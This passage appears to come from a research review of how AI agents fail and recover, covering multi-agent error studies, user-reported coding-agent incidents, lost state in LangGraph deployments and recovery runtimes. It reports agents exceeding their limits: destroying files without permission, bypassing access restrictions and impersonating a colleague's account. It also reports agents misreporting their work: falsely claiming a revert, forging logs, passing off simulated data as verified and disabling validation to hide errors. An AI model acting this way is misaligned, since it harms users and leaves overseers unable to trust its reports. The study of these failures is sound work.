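In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent assigned to check the work noted that some distances were "simulated", then reported the places as verified.

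Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In the other four, the error had spread to state shared by several agents. Even in the 35, recovery would have required detecting the error and choosing a checkpoint from before it, and only 31% of all the runs contained a clear warning.

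Agents tried to recover in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these attempts fully removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent got stuck again in a slightly different way. In the annotator's judgement, an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs. That figure is untested because nobody reran the tasks with such a reviewer.

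The median is early partly because the study picks the earliest error when several in a run each lead to the final failure. The study therefore can't show whether agents make more mistakes early in a run, which would be a reason to check more often there. The runs were also short, so an agent that works all night may fail differently. The median length was 9 steps for one of the two Who&When systems and 33 for the other, and an agent 18% of the way through a nine-step run is on its second step.

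The sample and the annotation both have limits. The two collections held 203 runs. Wang and colleagues left out seven very long ones and annotated 96 of the remaining 196 before their budget ran out. They then dropped one that turned out to have a correct answer, leaving 95. They chose runs in batches balanced by length, not at random. Claude did the annotation, and no human annotated the same runs with the same protocol. As a partial check, the researchers compared Claude's annotations with existing human labels for the step that decided each failure. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the Who&When runs. The two need not match exactly, because a decisive mistake can come after the error that led to it.

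A text search, which doesn't depend on the annotator, covered all 184 Who&When runs and found that 26 of the 58 runs by the Magentic-One system had crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed a different agent in 21 of those 25 runs, so a developer who trusted their labels would try to improve the wrong component.

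The 95 runs contain almost no changes to outside systems, but Wang and colleagues also describe a run from another benchmark in which the agent made one. In a simulated company, the agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A limit on turns without progress would have ended the wait much sooner, but neither the limit nor restoring a checkpoint would have changed the account name back.

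### Incidents with coding agents

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied harm that users reported during ordinary programming work. They collected 16,586 GitHub issues from 13 repositories of coding models and tools. They used three language models to narrow these to 789 candidates, and three people confirmed 547 as safety incidents. The researchers rated 326 of the incidents as high or critical in severity. The table lists the categories most relevant to recovery and completion. An incident can belong to more than one category.

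| What the agent did | Incidents | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroyed data, code or system files without permission | 134 | 24.5% |
| Got around an access restriction | 100 | 18.3% |
| Lost track of earlier work or constraints | 89 | 16.3% |
| Claimed to have done something without evidence of doing it | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forged evidence, such as a log | 53 | 9.7% |
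| Presented flawed or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
| Masked a failure instead of fixing it | 13 | 2.4% |

These percentages are shares of confirmed incidents, not of tasks or runs, so the 2.4% for masked failures doesn't measure how often agents mask failures.

In one of those 13 incidents, an agent that was supposed to fix mismatched data types commented out the failing validation code, which removed both the error and the protection the code provided, and left notes to finish the job later. This category is probably undercounted, since a user who sees the error go away may have no reason to file a report. Al Hasan and Biswas also judged that reward hacking, which they call reward exploitation, contributed to 122 incidents (22.3%).

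False reports can also make recovery harder. A developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live system without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then said that it had reverted the change and that a comparison with the saved version showed no differences, but the change was still there. If the harness had run the comparison itself and shown the developer the output, the false report would have been obvious.

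In another incident, an agent set up a $375-a-month database for a small development dataset, and the developer noticed only six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400. A limit on tokens or tool calls would not have helped, because the expense began with a few calls and continued after the run ended. If an agent can buy services, its budget *B* has to include the future cost of what it buys.

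Bug fixing and system configuration account for over 65% of the incidents. Al Hasan and Biswas argue that tasks which let an agent change things are more dangerous than read-only ones. That is plausible, but the share may be high because people use coding agents mostly for fixing bugs. The severity ratings are somewhat better evidence for the argument. About two thirds of the incidents in bug fixing and configuration were rated high or critical, compared with less than half of those in documentation and optimisation.

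People did the final coding in this study and agreed closely in trial rounds, so the categories are more reliable than those in the two studies that relied on AI coders. The underlying facts are less certain, because the researchers had users' accounts but usually not the full record of the run. Some users also quoted the agent's own explanation of its behaviour, which is weak evidence of the cause. Most of the incidents happened between mid-2025 and January 2026, so they involve older models.

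### State that disappears on a restart

Bug reports can't show how many projects have a weakness that hasn't caused trouble yet. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) counts such weaknesses in 433 open-source agent systems that use the LangGraph framework and run in containers. A hosting platform may stop, restart or replace a container during normal operation, but LangGraph lets an agent continue a conversation across many requests or pause indefinitely until a person approves an action.

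The researchers compared the two sides' documentation and derived 14 guarantees a deployment needs, such as keeping saved state after a restart. They then checked each project's code and configuration for the guarantees that applied to it.

| Weakness | Systems affected |
|---|---|
| Loses saved state when the program restarts | 99 of 265 that need to keep state (37.4%) |
| Loses saved state when the platform replaces the container | 110 of the same 265 (41.5%) |
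| Loses a run that is waiting for a person | 23 of 56 (41.1%) |
| Has no way to resume interrupted background work | 54 of 61 (88.5%) |
| Leaves sandboxes or paid resources running after a sudden stop | 14 of 22 (63.6%) |

Of the 99 systems that lose their state on a restart, 77 include no permanent storage. The other 22 include a database or similar store but never save the agent's state to it.

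Keeping the saved state isn't enough to resume a run either. Of the 54 systems that can't resume background work, 28 keep their saved state after a restart, but nothing starts the unfinished run again. In the refund example, the shop would find a complete log in the morning, but 23 customers would still be waiting.

When LangGraph's production server shuts down, it gives running work up to 180 seconds to finish, but the container software Docker by default kills a program 10 seconds after asking it to stop. All eight production-server deployments that the researchers could assess had kept the 10-second default.

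Mastouri and colleagues tested their predictions by running 12 of the systems and causing ordinary events, such as restarts and replacements. They routed every request to the model through a recorder. To test whether a conversation had survived, they asked a question that depended on earlier messages and checked whether those messages reached the model. This measures what the harness restored, regardless of how well the model answers. To test interrupted work, they had the recorder hold back a model reply for up to a minute so that the event would occur mid-run.

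Fourteen of 16 predicted failures occurred. The other two were both predicted for one project, which ran on a ready-made server image with safeguards that weren't visible in its own code. All seven systems that were expected to pass and had clear test results passed. The researchers call their counts lower bounds because they left out unclear cases, but hidden safeguards could also make some of the counts too high.

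Restarting interrupted runs sometimes repeated work. When LangGraph's production server resumed a run, it reran the interrupted step, including its model call. Another system had no way to resume, so resending the request repeated every model call made before the interruption.

The researchers also found 122 repairs for failures of this kind in the histories of 63 projects, but only 80 fully solved the problem. Eleven of the 13 repairs meant to let work finish before a shutdown left the 10-second limit in place. Eleven of the 23 repairs meant to deal with interrupted runs were partial, and eight of those reported the interruption without resuming the run. When a payment agent doesn't know the outcome of an action, though, telling a person may be better than resuming.

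Unlike the incident reports, these percentages have a proper denominator, but it is the number of projects, not runs. About three in eight (37.4%) of the projects that need to keep state would lose it on a restart. This figure doesn't measure how often restarts happen, how many people use each project, or how much they would lose. The projects were public, written in Python and had at least 10 GitHub stars (user bookmarks). Some may be demonstrations whose owners don't mind losing a conversation, and companies' private systems may be better or worse.

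### Research guarantees and shipped tools

Research systems offer stronger guarantees than the tools people use, and several have done well on benchmarks. Perera and colleagues tested their compensation system, RAC, on three kinds of customer-service task from τ²-bench, with tool failures added.

| Task | Ordinary LangGraph agent | With RAC | SagaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 97% | 97% |
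| Retail | 90% | 100% | 98% |
| Telecom | 45% | 99% | 100% |

A run counted as a success if the agent completed the task or handed it over without leaving unwanted changes behind. The instructions described the possible failures in advance, which made recovery easier than it would be from unexpected ones. RAC did no better than SagaLLM on these tasks, so the results support compensation in general more than either system's version of it.

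Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix, which holds back irreversible actions until the rest of a transaction has succeeded, on τ-bench's retail tasks. When each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks with no leftover or duplicate changes. Replaying from a checkpoint did almost as well, with 16. Six other methods, including compensation without Atomix's other protections, finished between 0% and 7%. So this test doesn't show that compensation is enough, or that Atomix recovers from this mix of faults better than checkpoints do. The test with emails is stronger evidence for Atomix, because restoring a checkpoint can't recall a sent email.

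*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar runtime, which prepares and checks irreversible effects before releasing them. But Hapuarachchi found public reports of use for only one of the 12 research systems in the survey. That system, AgentScope, is a general agent framework, and the evidence for its use comes from its vendor. The papers on the 12 systems state 56 recovery guarantees in total. Twelve of these have a formal definition or proof, and none of the 56 has evidence from real use.

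Nearly all of the 38 shipped harnesses and runtimes offer checkpoints, approvals, sandboxes and logs, but none offers compensation for the external effects of an agent's actions. Langflow and Letta can clean up their own records when a later step fails, but this wouldn't cancel a customer's booking. The survey's search was limited, so it could have missed a poorly documented feature. Hapuarachchi is also a co-author of RAC and discloses this as a conflict of interest.

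The gap is understandable. Most of the surveyed tools are coding harnesses, which mainly change files, so a good undo may be enough for them. Compensation needs a reverse action for every tool, and the company behind an outside service may not provide one. A shop that adapts a coding harness to issue refunds therefore can't assume that the harness can reverse them, and would have to add the missing protections itself.

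A controlled experiment in *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the outside service. Agents did business tasks in simulated systems, in 2,880 pairs of runs. One run in each pair had no fault, and in the other a change took effect but the reply was lost, as at refund 17. The agents completed the task in 83.5% of the fault-free runs. When the fault-free run succeeded, the other run in the pair succeeded only 46.7% of the time.

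The experiment also compared recovery methods. Retrying alone succeeded in 42.8% of those cases. Keeping a local record of each action raised this only to 43.9%, because the record couldn't show whether the change had gone through. Adding idempotency keys raised it to 53.5%, though the 12 tasks differed so much that this gain could be due to chance. The gain was small because only three of the 12 services recognised keys. With those three, the agents always recovered and never created a duplicate. Five of the services with no protection against repeats produced a duplicate every time. The main experiment used two small Llama models, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents, but whether a service recognises keys doesn't depend on the model.

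Neither this experiment nor the user reports can show how often recovery fails in real use. Harness developers could count and publish how many runs are interrupted, how many resume, and how many of those pass an outside check. According to Hapuarachchi, harness projects seldom publish any measurements of their own recovery.
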